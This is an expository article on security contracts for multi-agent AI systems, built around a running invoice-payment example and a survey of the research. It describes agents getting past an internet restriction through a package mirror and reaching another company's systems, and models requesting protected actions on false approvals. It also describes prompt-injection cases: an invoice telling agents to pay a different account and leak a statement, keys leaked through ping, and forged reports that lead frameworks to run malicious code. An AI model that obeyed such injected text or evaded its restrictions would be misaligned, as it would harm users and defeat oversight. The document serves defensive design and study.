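# Explicit security contracts for multi-agent AI systems

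## What a security contract is and what it must state

A security contract for a multi-agent AI system is a machine-readable statement of who may cause what to happen. It lists the principals, the authority each one holds, the rules for where information may flow, the components that must work correctly because everything else depends on them, and the steps to take after a failure. Engineers can check the running system against the contract by proof, by testing, or with a monitor that blocks forbidden actions. Without a contract, calling the system "secure" has little definite meaning, because nobody has written down what would count as a breach.

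The name comes from design by contract, Bertrand Meyer's software engineering method, in which a programmer attaches preconditions, postconditions and invariants to a component, and assertions check them as the program runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a preprint that extends Meyer's idea to company agents, points out that the method assumes identical inputs produce identical outputs. Language models violate that assumption. They also introduce an adversary Meyer had no reason to consider, because a stranger can write part of a program's input in plain English and the program may obey it.

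### Agents, tools and injected instructions

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, the surrounding software (the runtime) executes the tool call, and the result goes back to the model as a new observation. The loop repeats until the task ends. A tool can be anything the runtime exposes to the model, from a file reader to a bank's payment interface. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into query tools, which read the outside world, and effect tools, which change it.

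A multi-agent system has several such agents that pass work among themselves. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) formally models each agent as having a language model, a set of tools and a memory, and adds one kind of move for the multi-agent case, sending a message to another agent. The receiver may hold tools and credentials that the sender lacks, so a message can lead to actions that the sender could not take itself.

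Prompt injection is text in data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of tokens, with no built-in mark of which part came from whom. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a finding that agents built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, followed injected instructions roughly 24% of the time, and nearly twice as often when the attacker reinforced the wording. Newer models may well resist better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. That conjecture explains why most of this literature assumes the model will fail and examines what the rest of the system does when that happens.

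The damage usually comes from a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The problem is much older than language models. Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that it reappears whenever an agent acts on content from an untrusted source.

The standard way for an operating system to handle untrusted programs is a reference monitor, a trusted component that permits or refuses each requested action according to a policy. The monitor helps only under complete mediation, which means that no protected action can bypass it. The July 2026 attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face shows how that condition fails. OpenAI had denied a group of agents under evaluation direct access to the internet. According to *Subjects, Not Authors*, the agents got around this restriction by turning a package mirror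 that they could legitimately use into a channel to one another, then chaining unknown vulnerabilities and exposed credentials to reach another company's production systems.

### One invoice and the five clauses

Ana asks an orchestrator agent to pay a $480 invoice from account 17 and sets a limit of $500. The orchestrator passes the invoice to a reader agent, which reports the payee and the amount. A payment agent can call the payment tool. An outsider wrote the invoice, and it contains a message, between the line items and the total, to any AI system that processes the page: the supplier's bank details have changed, so pay this other account instead and attach the latest statement of account 17 to the confirmation.

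If Ana's only protection were a $500 spending cap, a thief could have $480 sent to the wrong account, and the transfer would look ordinary in the log.

A security contract must first list its principals. A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service that the contract recognises as able to hold, grant or use authority. Without this list, nothing determines who may change the payee, because Ana's request and the outsider's sentence both reach the agents as English text. Papers define the term differently. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, uses "principal" for every separately addressable participant in a system, even when one underlying model runs them all. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for independent holders of credentials, who need not correspond one to one with agents.

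The contract must next state each principal's authority, meaning the actions it may cause on particular resources and the limits on those actions. If a second invoice arrives tomorrow, the payment agent will be able to pay it because the tool works and the credentials are still valid, but it may not have permission to. Foster distinguishes being able to do something from having permission to do it for a given goal, and only an authority clause records that permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the opposite as usual practice: frameworks give tools long-lived credentials, pass work to sub-agents without narrowing its scope, and rely on the model's own reasoning to protect sensitive actions.

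The information-flow clause specifies where the values in a payment may come from, such as whether the payee's account number may come from the invoice. Authority alone does not settle this. The agent has to use something from the invoice, or there would be no point in reading it. The clause therefore specifies labels for who may read each piece of data (confidentiality) and how far its source is trusted (integrity), along with the authorised exceptions. It covers both halves of the injected sentence, because the new bank details are untrusted data entering a protected action and the account statement is secret data being sent out.

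The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components whose correct working the security claim depends on. Unless the TCB is listed, nobody can tell whether Ana's money is still safe when the reader agent's model obeys the outsider, because the claim may have assumed that the reader works correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in the TCB, and excludes the model. If the system checks payees against Ana's register of suppliers, the register also belongs to the TCB, because anyone who can edit it can redirect the money without the monitor blocking the payment.

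The last clause covers recovery semantics, the rules for what the system revokes, restores, compensates or leaves standing after a failure or breach. If the wrong payment went out at ten and Ana noticed at noon, the clause must state whether the payment agent keeps its authority in the meantime and who tries to get the money back. Stopping the attack does not settle either question. Yang and colleagues point out that in larger systems too, removing the source of a compromise does not undo what agents have already copied into memory, credentials or delegated tasks.

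Ana's contract could look like this in English. A deployed version would express the same terms in a policy language that a monitor can evaluate.

| Clause | Terms for Ana's payment |
|---|---|
| Principals | Ana grants authority. The orchestrator, the reader agent and the payment agent may use what she grants. The invoice's author has no standing. |
| Authority | One payment of at most $500 from account 17, for this invoice, before midnight. The orchestrator may hand this authority to the payment agent and may not widen it. The reader agent may open the invoice and nothing else. |
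| Information flow | Invoice text is untrusted. It may supply the amount. It may supply the payee only if the bank account matches Ana's supplier register. Balances and statements of account 17 may go to Ana alone. |
| TCB | The reference monitor, the payment tool, the supplier register, the key store and the operating system that isolates the agents. No language model. |
| Recovery semantics | After a wrong or suspect payment the monitor cancels the grant and refuses further calls, the payment service asks the bank to recall the money, and Ana receives the log. Money that the bank cannot recall remains a loss to Ana. |

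These terms defeat the injected sentence, provided the TCB works and nothing bypasses the monitor, but they still allow overcharging. The invoice is for $480 and the limit is $500, so a dishonest supplier whose account is in the register could bill $499 and collect it without breaching the contract. A contract helps people find such gaps, but only if someone reads it.

### Proposals and effects

A proposal is what a model asks to do, and an effect is what actually happens in the outside world, such as money leaving an account or a message reaching an inbox. In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) argue that language-model agents commonly merge two decisions that security systems keep separate, choosing an action and determining whether anyone has authorised it. Once these merge, influencing the model's reasoning is enough to cause an unauthorised effect. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026),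 founders of the security vendor ZAST.AI, add a step between proposal and effect called admission, the moment when a control authorises a specific action.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much proposals and effects can differ. Their tasks resemble Ana's; in one illustration, the approval behind a $100 expense claim is false. The tool pays only if it receives a valid proof that enough of the people entitled to sign have done so. Given an invalid proof, the model Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests, so an evaluator would report a failure rate of about half by counting proposals but zero by counting effects. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the zero is expected because a deterministic check rejects invalid proofs by construction. The experiment therefore measures the models' behaviour,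 and the result is a good reason not to make a model the final safeguard.

A contract governs effects because effects are what a monitor can recognise and stop. In the running example used by David and colleagues, a security firm sends an agent to test a client's web servers, with permission to make read-only requests to one domain. A permitted request returns a redirect to a similar-looking domain outside the agreed scope. The monitor allows the first request and refuses the one that follows the redirect, whether the agent made it out of diligence or because of instructions on a hostile page. David and colleagues derive a theorem from this design that holds for any model, including a deliberately malicious one. The proof assumes that every effect of the modelled kinds passes the monitor before it happens, which must be established separately for a real deployment.

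On the same view, a forbidden action that the monitor blocks is not a violation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adopts this convention explicitly. Repeated attempts to rob Ana are a reason to log the agent's proposals and perhaps replace the agent, even if none succeeds, but they do not change what the contract should forbid.

*Subjects, Not Authors* goes further and calls the boundary between a model's decision and the event in the world "the only place enforcement is possible". That seems slightly too strong, because a designer can also act earlier, for example by keeping the invoice's text away from the model that plans the payment. Even then, the payment still needs a check, since the planner's request takes effect only when the tool carries it out.

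The check has to bind the details of an action as well as its type, because software can execute something the approval did not cover. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, from three deployed agent products. In twelve of them, the approval did not cover the effect that the software executed. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed. If Ana approves a payment to her supplier but the payment tool receives a different account number, her money goes to an account she did not approve. Liao and colleagues call details such as the payee, the amount and the source account authority-bearing arguments, and separate them from payload such as the text of a message.

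That separation suits their aim of controlling what an agent does to the outside world, and they leave the secrecy of the payload to other mechanisms. Ana's contract must cover that secrecy too, because a payment confirmation could have the correct payee and still disclose the statement of account 17 in an attachment.

The contract also cannot simply list tools by name, because different tools can have the same effect. Zheng and Yang call two actions effect-equivalent when they produce the same effects, and note that email, a browser, a shell and a remote agent may all leak the same data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks, including one in which an injected prompt in a code file told the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a command that tests whether a machine is reachable. Claude Code asked for human approval before running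 many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, and the lookup of the machine's name carried the keys to the attacker's server. Under the division into query tools and effect tools, `ping` looks like a query, but it had the effect of leaking the keys.

A contract over effects does not prevent every harm. A hijacked agent can still produce bad advice, as Zheng and Yang concede. If the reader agent persuades Ana that a fraudulent supplier is genuine, she may add it to the register herself. Authorisation also does not establish that a claim is true. In a further check that Zhu and colleagues ran on a single model, a false claim with valid signatures from compromised signers could pass the gate.

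### What other authors call a contract

*Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counted 3 papers on the security of language-model agents from 2023 and 121 from 2025, and found the terminology still unsettled. For example, papers from 2026, mostly preprints, use "contract" for documents that describe quite different things.

For Yang and colleagues the object is a defence. Their five-part defence contract is a form for stating what a protective measure claims to do:

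- The path target is the risk, or the segment of an attack's route, that the defence must interrupt.
- Observation covers what the defender can see, which may be a single message or the full record of an execution.
- Intervention covers what the defender can change, and when.
- The trust boundary lists what must remain trustworthy, for instance authenticated identities, complete logs or an honest majority of participants.
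- Recovery states what the defender can still contain, revoke or repair once prevention has failed.

For the monitor in front of Ana's payment tool, the path in the form runs from the invoice through the reader agent and the orchestrator to the payment. The monitor observes payment calls and their arguments, and it can refuse a call before money moves. Its trust boundary includes the supplier register. It recovers nothing on its own. Filling in the form also exposes an omission. If the reader agent could send email, the statement of account 17 could leave by a route this monitor does not observe. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that blocking one step of an attack does not close every route to the protected effect.

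The defence contract shares two entries with the system's own contract, since its trust boundary corresponds to the TCB and both end with recovery. It doesn't state who holds authority or which flows are permissible, and it relies on someone having already written down the property to be protected. The two contracts therefore work best together, with the system's contract setting the terms and the defence contract stating how far a particular measure upholds them.

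Several authors write contracts for parts of a system. Zheng and Yang give each component a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees, the fields it must preserve, and the changes it may make. *APPA* (2026) gives each tool a contract that states the labels its results will carry and the conditions that must hold before a call. Foster wants contracts at the interface between an agent and a service to distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

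Others write a contract for a task. Liao and colleagues derive theirs from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. *Agent Contracts* (2026) also attaches its contract to a task, but the terms cover resources, time and quality, with a rule that conserves budgets when agents delegate. A budget limit may not prevent theft, since an agent could transfer $480 to a thief without exceeding it.

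Another group specifies an agent's behaviour. Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) restates in full, combine preconditions, invariants, governance policies and a map from violations to corrective actions. Their constraints are hard or soft. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but a violation of a soft one is tolerated if the agent corrects itself within a bounded window. This tolerance makes sense for a system whose outputs vary from run to run, and it would suit a rule about tone or formatting. It suits Ana's statement badly because the agent can't undo a leak by correcting itself, and most clauses of a security contract therefore have to be hard.

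No common format for security contracts has emerged. The security vendor Zenity launched the *Agent Control Standard* (ACS) in May 2026, and it has since moved to OWASP, a non-profit known for its software security guidance. The standard defines hooks, which are points where an agent platform lets outside software inspect or stop an action, and how policies act through them. Microsoft's separate *Agent Control Specification*, also abbreviated ACS, is built around a portable manifest of where, when and how a system evaluates its policies. Microsoft labels it a public preview and warns that details of the manifest may change. NIST, the US standards agency, opened an initiative on agent standards in early 2026 by asking for comments, with guidelines to follow. The trade publication Forkast expects the OWASP and NIST efforts to converge with a third by the Agentic AI Foundation, but notes that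 the three bodies work without formal coordination.

Even if one of the two control formats became the standard, it would cover only part of a security contract. Both mainly standardise how systems consult and enforce a policy, and leave the policy's content to whoever writes it. As Zheng and Yang point out, a hook provides a place to intercept an action but does not specify which facts about the action's origin and authority must still be attached at that point. The payment monitor could receive every call through a standard hook and still be unable to determine whether the account number came from Ana's register or from the invoice.

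## Naming the principals

Ana's contract names the orchestrator, the reader agent and the payment agent, but the monitor in front of the payment tool receives only a network request with a signature or token attached. It has to determine which principal sent the request. If it gets this wrong, it applies one principal's limits to a request from someone else.

### Agent, model, process and credential holder

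"The payment agent" can refer to four things. The agent is a program with a purpose and some tools. The model that chooses its actions may run on a provider's servers and serve thousands of other customers at once. The process is one running copy of the program, and it ends when the machine restarts. The credential holder is whoever controls the key that the payment service checks. The payment agent might run as six processes, share a model with the reader agent, and sign everything with a key that belongs to the finance department.

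Each way of merging the four causes a different fault. If the contract named the model as the principal, the reader agent would acquire the payment agent's authority, because both run on that model. If the monitor counted payments per process, a limit of one payment would allow six. If the log recorded only the key, nobody could tell which program had asked for the money. Merging also weakens approvals, because requiring two agents to agree adds little protection when one injected sentence can persuade both. Yang and colleagues list shared models, prompts and evidence as reasons separate participants may behave alike.

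The rival definitions of "principal" suit different research questions. Yang and colleagues use the wide definition because they study how an attacker's influence spreads, and a participant that only forwards messages can still carry it. Under it, a planner, a critic and a verifier working inside one participant count as one principal. Zhu and colleagues use the narrow one because they ask who can approve an action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a third way, for the humans or artificial systems that delegate objectives to agents.

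The reader agent is a principal in the first sense but not in the second, because its signature does not count towards a payment. It is a principal in the third sense only if it hands work to another agent. A contract needs to list every principal in the first sense, since a participant missing from the list has no stated limits. The contract should then record separately whose signatures can approve an action and who controls each signing key.

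### The "speaks for" relation

In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) worked out how a monitor can trace a network connection to a name. In their theory, principals make statements, including requests. Principal A speaks for principal B, written A ⇒ B, if we may treat any statement by A as though B had made it. People and organisations can reach a computer only through a channel, such as a keyboard line or an encrypted connection, so the monitor starts from the channel and looks for a chain of "speaks for" links that ends at a name in its access rule. The links are transitive, so if a key speaks for the payment agent and the payment agent speaks for the finance department, the key speaks for the finance department.

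New links come from the handoff rule. If A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A. This is a special case, because saying something doesn't usually make it true; Ana can't make an invoice genuine by saying that it is.

If Ana gives the payment agent her own key, the agent speaks for her without qualification, and the payment service has to treat every request it sends as hers. Lampson and colleagues offer a narrower arrangement, the compound principal "B for A", meaning B acting on behalf of A. A must state that B may act for it, and B must accept. B then makes requests by quoting A. Because Ana's job passes through the orchestrator, the payment agent speaks for "payment agent for (orchestrator for Ana)". The access rule on account 17 can allow that compound principal one payment and allow the payment agent nothing in its own right.

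Quoting also applies to the invoice. Lampson and colleagues write A|B for A quoting B, and warn that A could be mistaken or lying. The orchestrator receives the new bank details as the reader agent quoting the invoice's author. No chain of delegation connects this statement to Ana, because she never said that either the reader agent or the invoice's author speaks for her.

The theory no longer helps once the injected sentence reaches the payment agent's model. If the model then requests the transfer in Ana's name, the channel and the delegation are both valid, and the monitor attributes the request to the payment agent acting for Ana. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem. The chain establishes who is asking and on whose behalf, but not where the agent got the account number. Lampson and colleagues explicitly set aside information flow, which is one reason Ana's contract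 has a separate clause for it.

### Three graphs and a proof check

Zhu and colleagues describe a system with three structures, because one participant may carry a message, another may approve an action, and a third may perform it.

- The communication graph has an arrow from one participant to another if the first can deliver messages to the second.
- The authorisation hypergraph lists, for each protected action, the sets of principals whose joint signatures are enough to approve it. (An edge in a hypergraph can join any number of points, so each sufficient set is one edge.)
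- The execution graph shows who can request each action from a tool, and whether the tool checks a proof of approval first.

In Ana's system, the reader agent can reach the orchestrator in the communication graph. It is not in any approving set for the payment and has no arrow to the payment tool. It can therefore mislead the others but cannot approve or request a payment itself.

The tool accepts a proof only if it passes three tests. Binding requires the signatures to cover this particular action, object, stated value, version and scope, so that an approval for one invoice can't pay another. Freshness requires the proof to fall within its time window. The last test requires qualified signers. If S is the set of distinct principals with authentic signatures on the proof, S must contain at least one of the approving sets Q listed for the action:

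accept = bound AND fresh AND (some approving set Q is contained in S)

Five signatures from the same principal count as one. The tool verifies the signatures itself, while the model requesting the action may see only a text description of the proof.

The authority cut is the size of the smallest approving set, κ = min |Q|. Under certain assumptions, it is the number of signers an attacker must compromise to obtain a valid proof of a false claim. Suppose Ana's company has three available signers: Ana, Ben and Chloe.

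| Signing rule | Approving sets | Authority cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | {Ana} | 1 |
| Ana and Ben together | {Ana, Ben} | 2 |
| Any two of the three | {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, Chloe}, {Ben, Chloe} | 2 |

A thief who steals Ana's key can produce a valid proof under the first rule. Under the two-of-three rule, S would be {Ana}, which contains none of the three pairs, so the tool refuses. If the thief steals a second key, S contains a pair and the tool accepts. The last two rules have the same cut, but two-of-three is weaker because the thief has three pairs to choose from. Its advantage is that payments can continue while one signer is on holiday.

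The cut assumes that different parties control the keys. If one administrator can reset both Ben's and Chloe's, a single break-in is enough, whatever the table shows. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) treat everything under shared control as one trust domain and count domains instead of components. They work for the security company Havenlon and applied the method to a model of its protocol. The ordinary route to the protected action needed five trust domains, but replacing a certificate reduced that to three. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the figures come from analysing the protocol, so they don't establish how a deployed system behaves. The example still shows why a count of signers should include the people who can replace a signer's credentials.

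A valid proof can still carry a false claim, because the tool checks who signed and when but cannot independently check the facts. Compromised signers can attest to anything. The facts may also change after an honest signature, and the freshness check covers only the proof's age. Ana and Ben might also both be fooled by a forged invoice and sign in good faith, producing a valid proof without any stolen key. Zhu and colleagues exclude this last case by assuming that honest signers never sign unsupported false claims. In an ordinary office, that assumption will probably fail more often than the cryptography does.

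### How models treat routes and signatures

Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments on synthetic tasks in which an approval claim was true in one version and false in the other. The model could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. In the basic design, it read the same text in both versions and had no other way to tell them apart. The experiments measure how readily a model acts on a claim. The models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, though not all four in every study.

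The first study varied a message's route but kept its final wording fixed. Over 120 tasks and 12,480 model calls, none of 27 comparisons showed a clear change of 10 percentage points or more. When the relaying agents could rewrite the message, the route mattered for some models. Under one signing policy, switching between two routes reduced the rate of actions executed on false claims by 33.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, left Nemotron's unchanged and raised Llama's by 6.7. No large effect appeared in three or more models. The rewriting study covered only 30 tasks, and its routes differed in several ways at once, so it can't rank one layout above another. It does suggest that anyone comparing layouts should check how the relays changed the text.

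Signatures made some models more willing to act. In a study of 24 tasks, adding authenticated, delegated approval raised the rate of requests to act on false claims by 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points for Claude and 33.3 to 37.5 for Nemotron. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts. A later study presented the sender's verified identity without any grant of authority, and the results were erratic. The identity made no difference for Claude, which never requested the action, or for Llama, which requested it on 98.3% of false claims. Nemotron's rate fell from 50.0% to zero with the identity but rose to 83.3% with irrelevant metadata in the same format, so the drop is weak evidence of caution. Designers can't rely on a model to treat a signature as the contract specifies.

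The trials with invalid proofs tested what happens when the model gets this wrong. Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action about half the time in these trials, and the gate blocked every request. GPT-5.4 requested it in 0.8% of its 240 cases, and Claude in none. In 257 cases, the researchers showed the model the true state of the record after a refusal, and it chose a safe step every time. A model can read an old date but can't see that a signature fails to verify, and in a separate test of ten kinds of defect, only the replay of an out-of-date proof produced a large drop in requests in at least three models.

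The authority cut limits which proofs an attacker can construct, but it does not predict what a model will request. Nemotron requested the action on 40% to 50% of false claims even when no signer was compromised. In a study that only Llama qualified for, the system executed none of the false claims when too few signers were compromised to reach the cut, and all of them once enough were. Zhu and colleagues had screened the models partly on their behaviour in a pilot, so the result tests the mechanism but provides little evidence about models in general. Requiring more signers may also prevent action on true claims. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of them. A test of all three structures in one end-to-end workflow produced no usable evidence because some relays had passed on malformed messages.

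### Binding an identity to a running agent

All of this assumes that a key belongs to the agent the contract names. Companies already have to establish this for ordinary server software, and many proposals for agents reuse their solution, the *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* (SPIFFE). SPIFFE gives identities to workloads, and it defines a workload as a single piece of software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose.

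In SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, a server keeps a registry of workload identities and the conditions for issuing each one. A small helper program runs on every machine and first proves to the server which machine it is on. When a workload requests its identity, the helper queries the operating system about the process rather than requiring a password. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, lists the properties the helper can check, including the user account the process runs under and a digest of its software image. If these meet the conditions in the registry, the workload receives a short-lived certificate or token that contains its name. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it.

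In Lampson's terms, the certificate establishes that a key speaks for the payment agent's workload, but it doesn't establish the "for Ana" part. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes SPIFFE as strictly a solution for authentication, so the statement that Ana has delegated something must come from elsewhere. One proposed source is OAuth, the web's usual protocol for granting an application access on a user's behalf. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the specification for using SPIFFE identities to authenticate clients to OAuth servers is still an IETF draft. *AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block already runs a combination of SPIFFE and OAuth in production.

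A workload identity also stays the same when the agent's behaviour changes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, notes that such an identity confirms what a workload is, but that an agent's behaviour matters too. The payment agent's software image is identical before and after its model reads the injected sentence, so it would pass the same checks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) authenticates every tool call against the human who most recently authorised the session. This identifies the session behind a request more precisely than a workload identity does, but a hijacked model can still make a bad call within Ana's session.

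*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) starts by identifying the person rather than the machine. Users register with a central service, the Provider, which relies on an outside identity service to confirm that each one is human. The user then creates the agent's keys and signs a record that ties them to the agent's name, device and network address. The Provider checks the record and adds its own signature. Each agent also has a contact policy, which lists who may approach it and how often. When one agent wants to contact another, it asks the Provider, which issues a one-time key if the policy allows the contact. The two agents use that key to set up an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and then communicate directly.

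The researchers ran eight attacks against an implementation. The system blocked seven, including an agent that presented another agent's registration and one that reused a token issued to someone else. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token could communicate until the token expired or ran out of requests. The researchers assumed that attackers could not break the cryptography or fool the human check. With agents on different continents and ten requests per token, the protocol added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took about half a minute or longer.

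SAGA also assumes that the Provider is honest. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), two of whose authors helped design SAGA, demonstrates attacks that are possible when the Provider is compromised. A compromised Provider can skip the human check and admit users whom nobody can trace, and recovery may require every user to verify again. Copying the Provider across machines that must agree on each decision gave the strongest protection, but reduced throughput for the most common requests to roughly 1% of the original. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of the original throughput, but it detects misbehaviour instead of preventing it.

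### Spawned, copied and short-lived agents

An orchestrator may create a helper for one task and discard it a minute later. Researchers disagree about whether workload identity is fast enough for such agents. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol, argues that issuing certificates takes too long. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a design that issues a fresh SPIFFE certificate for each agent's session. SAGA is a different system, but it gives a rough sense of the delay. Its Provider took 213 milliseconds to register an agent, mostly to issue the certificate and update the registry. That is short compared with the time a model usually needs for a task, but it could add up in a system that creates thousands of helpers.

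Speed may matter less than whose identity the new agent should have. SAGA allows only human users to register agents, so an agent that copies itself can't obtain a name for the copy, which has to use its parent's keys. Syros and colleagues count this as protection, since the copy can do no more than its parent could. Copying doesn't raise the request limit either, because the receiving agent counts requests against the token, whoever sends them. But parent and copy are one principal to everyone else, so the log can't show which of them made a request, and blocking the copy means blocking the parent too. SPIFFE has a milder version of the same problem, since one workload may have many running instances.

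Giving every spawned agent its own identity makes the log clearer but creates a risk wherever the system counts participants. An orchestrator could create ten reviewers and outvote three honest ones. Yang and colleagues warn that a claim such as "safe while fewer than a third of the members are malicious" is incomplete unless the system defines who may join and how spawned members inherit trust. The rule that repeated signatures count once doesn't help, because each new agent would sign with a different key.

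Ana's contract could avoid both problems by separating identification from approval. A spawned agent would get its own name for the log, with a record of its parent and of Ana as the person it acts for. It would draw on its parent's $500 limit instead of receiving a new one, and its signature would never count towards approving a payment. The monitor would have to keep one running total for all agents sharing the limit, because two copies that each track it locally could both pay the invoice.

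## Granting, narrowing and revoking authority

Once the monitor traces a request to the payment agent acting for Ana, it must decide whether Ana's grant covers that request. That depends on how the system represents authority and on what happens to the grant each time one agent hands work to another.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Software commonly relies on ambient authority, which a program can use without identifying its source. If the payment agent's process holds the finance department's key, the payment service accepts any payment the department could make. The call doesn't show whether the payment is for Ana's invoice, someone else's or no invoice at all. An attacker who takes over the agent's model with an injected sentence can therefore use all the access the key gives.

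With capabilities, the payment agent starts with no authority. Ana's request creates an unforgeable token for one payment of at most $500 from account 17, and the agent must present that token with the call. If the agent also handles an invoice for Ben, it holds a separate token for his job and must choose which one to present. Hardy's 1988 article on the confused deputy has the subtitle "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability doesn't make the payment agent harder to fool, and a hijacked model can still misuse Ana's token. But it can't spend the rest of the department's money, because it has no token for that money.

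Engineers can build a capability as a table entry or as a signed token. With a table, the monitor stores the terms and the agent holds only an identifier, which the monitor looks up on each call. A signed token carries its own terms. *Delegation Without Trust* describes macaroons, a kind of signed token that any holder can narrow by adding conditions but none can widen. Adding a condition produces a new keyed hash, computed from the condition and the previous hash. The holder passes on only the newest hash. A recipient can't recover the earlier hash from it, and so can't remove the condition without invalidating the token.

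### Narrowing a grant at each hop

Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may be narrower than its source and never wider. Write A₀ for the set of calls that Ana's grant permits, and G₁, G₂ and so on for the grants that each delegator then writes. The authority that an agent holds after hop i is

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Gᵢ

and after n hops it is

Aₙ = A₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

An intersection contains only what all of its parts contain, so Aₙ is a subset of A₀ no matter how many agents handle the task or what they write in their grants. The intersection of two limits on an amount is the smaller limit, and the intersection of two expiry times is the earlier one.

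The first two columns of terms in the table show Ana's payment going as planned. The last two show a hijacked orchestrator trying to grant more authority than it has.

| | Ana to orchestrator | Orchestrator to payment agent | Hijacked orchestrator's grant | What the payment agent would then hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Open invoice, pay | Pay | Pay, change limits | Pay |
| Account | 17 | 17 | Any | 17 |
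| Amount | At most $500 | At most $480 | At most $50,000 | At most $500 |
| Payee | Any account in the supplier register | This supplier's registered account | Anyone | Any account in the supplier register |
| Uses | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Expiry | Midnight | 6 pm | Next month | Midnight |

If the hijacked orchestrator's terms took effect, the thief could collect $50,000 a hundred times. Attenuation limits the worst outcome to one payment of up to $500 to the wrong registered supplier. The planned grant is tighter still, but its $480 limit comes from the invoice, so a supplier who bills $499 gets a limit of $499. The monitor also needs its shared running total to enforce the limit on the number of uses.

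*Delegation Without Trust* simulates how many actions a compromised sub-agent could perform. Across 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a sub-agent that inherited its parent's credential could perform all 8,100, while one with an attenuated grant could perform 1.5 on average. The size of that gap means little, since the researchers chose the size of the environment. The useful finding is that the number of actions under an attenuated grant depends on the task and stays the same as a company adds tools, while the number under an inherited credential grows with every tool.

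### How a false report redirects a system

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed that systems that passed work between agents without such limits could be made to run malicious code. They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each trial, the user made an ordinary request, such as asking for the contents of a web page, that exposed the system to hostile content.

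The attack targeted the messages agents use to coordinate. Its text imitated an operational report, so the agent that read it passed it on as its own report of the task's progress. The orchestrator accepted that report and sent the work to an agent that could run programs. Triedman and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy problem.

Each combination of framework, model and wording was tested ten times. Averaged over the models, the web attack got as far as running the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Rates for single models ranged from 2% to 100%. Older injection templates, which give the model a direct instruction, succeeded in 0% or 1% of trials. The published averages for AutoGen are 6 to 19 percentage points lower than the simple means of the per-model rates listed beside them, so they are best treated as approximate.

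In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, then reported success to the orchestrator, which gave the order to run it. The coding agent's caution didn't protect the system because its warnings never reached the orchestrator.

The rates come from old models in default configurations. The design weakness, which generalizes more readily, is that the agent running programs had authority to run any program, whatever the user had asked for. A user who asks to see a web page has not given permission to execute code. If the frameworks had treated that request as A₀, no chain of delegation from it could have included that permission, and a monitor would have refused the final step even if every agent had been fooled.

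### Whether limits survive ordinary delegation

A limit can also lose its effect without an attack. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift. A restriction may still appear in a prompt or summary after it has stopped governing the action it was meant to control.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 600 office tasks with no injected text and no malicious agents. Each task combines work that the user wants done with actions that the user reserves. In one task, which is close to Ana's case, the agents must check a week's pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approves. The tool that issues payments is available throughout. The researchers tested a single agent, networks of peers, and hierarchies in which supervisors pass work to the agents that hold the tools.

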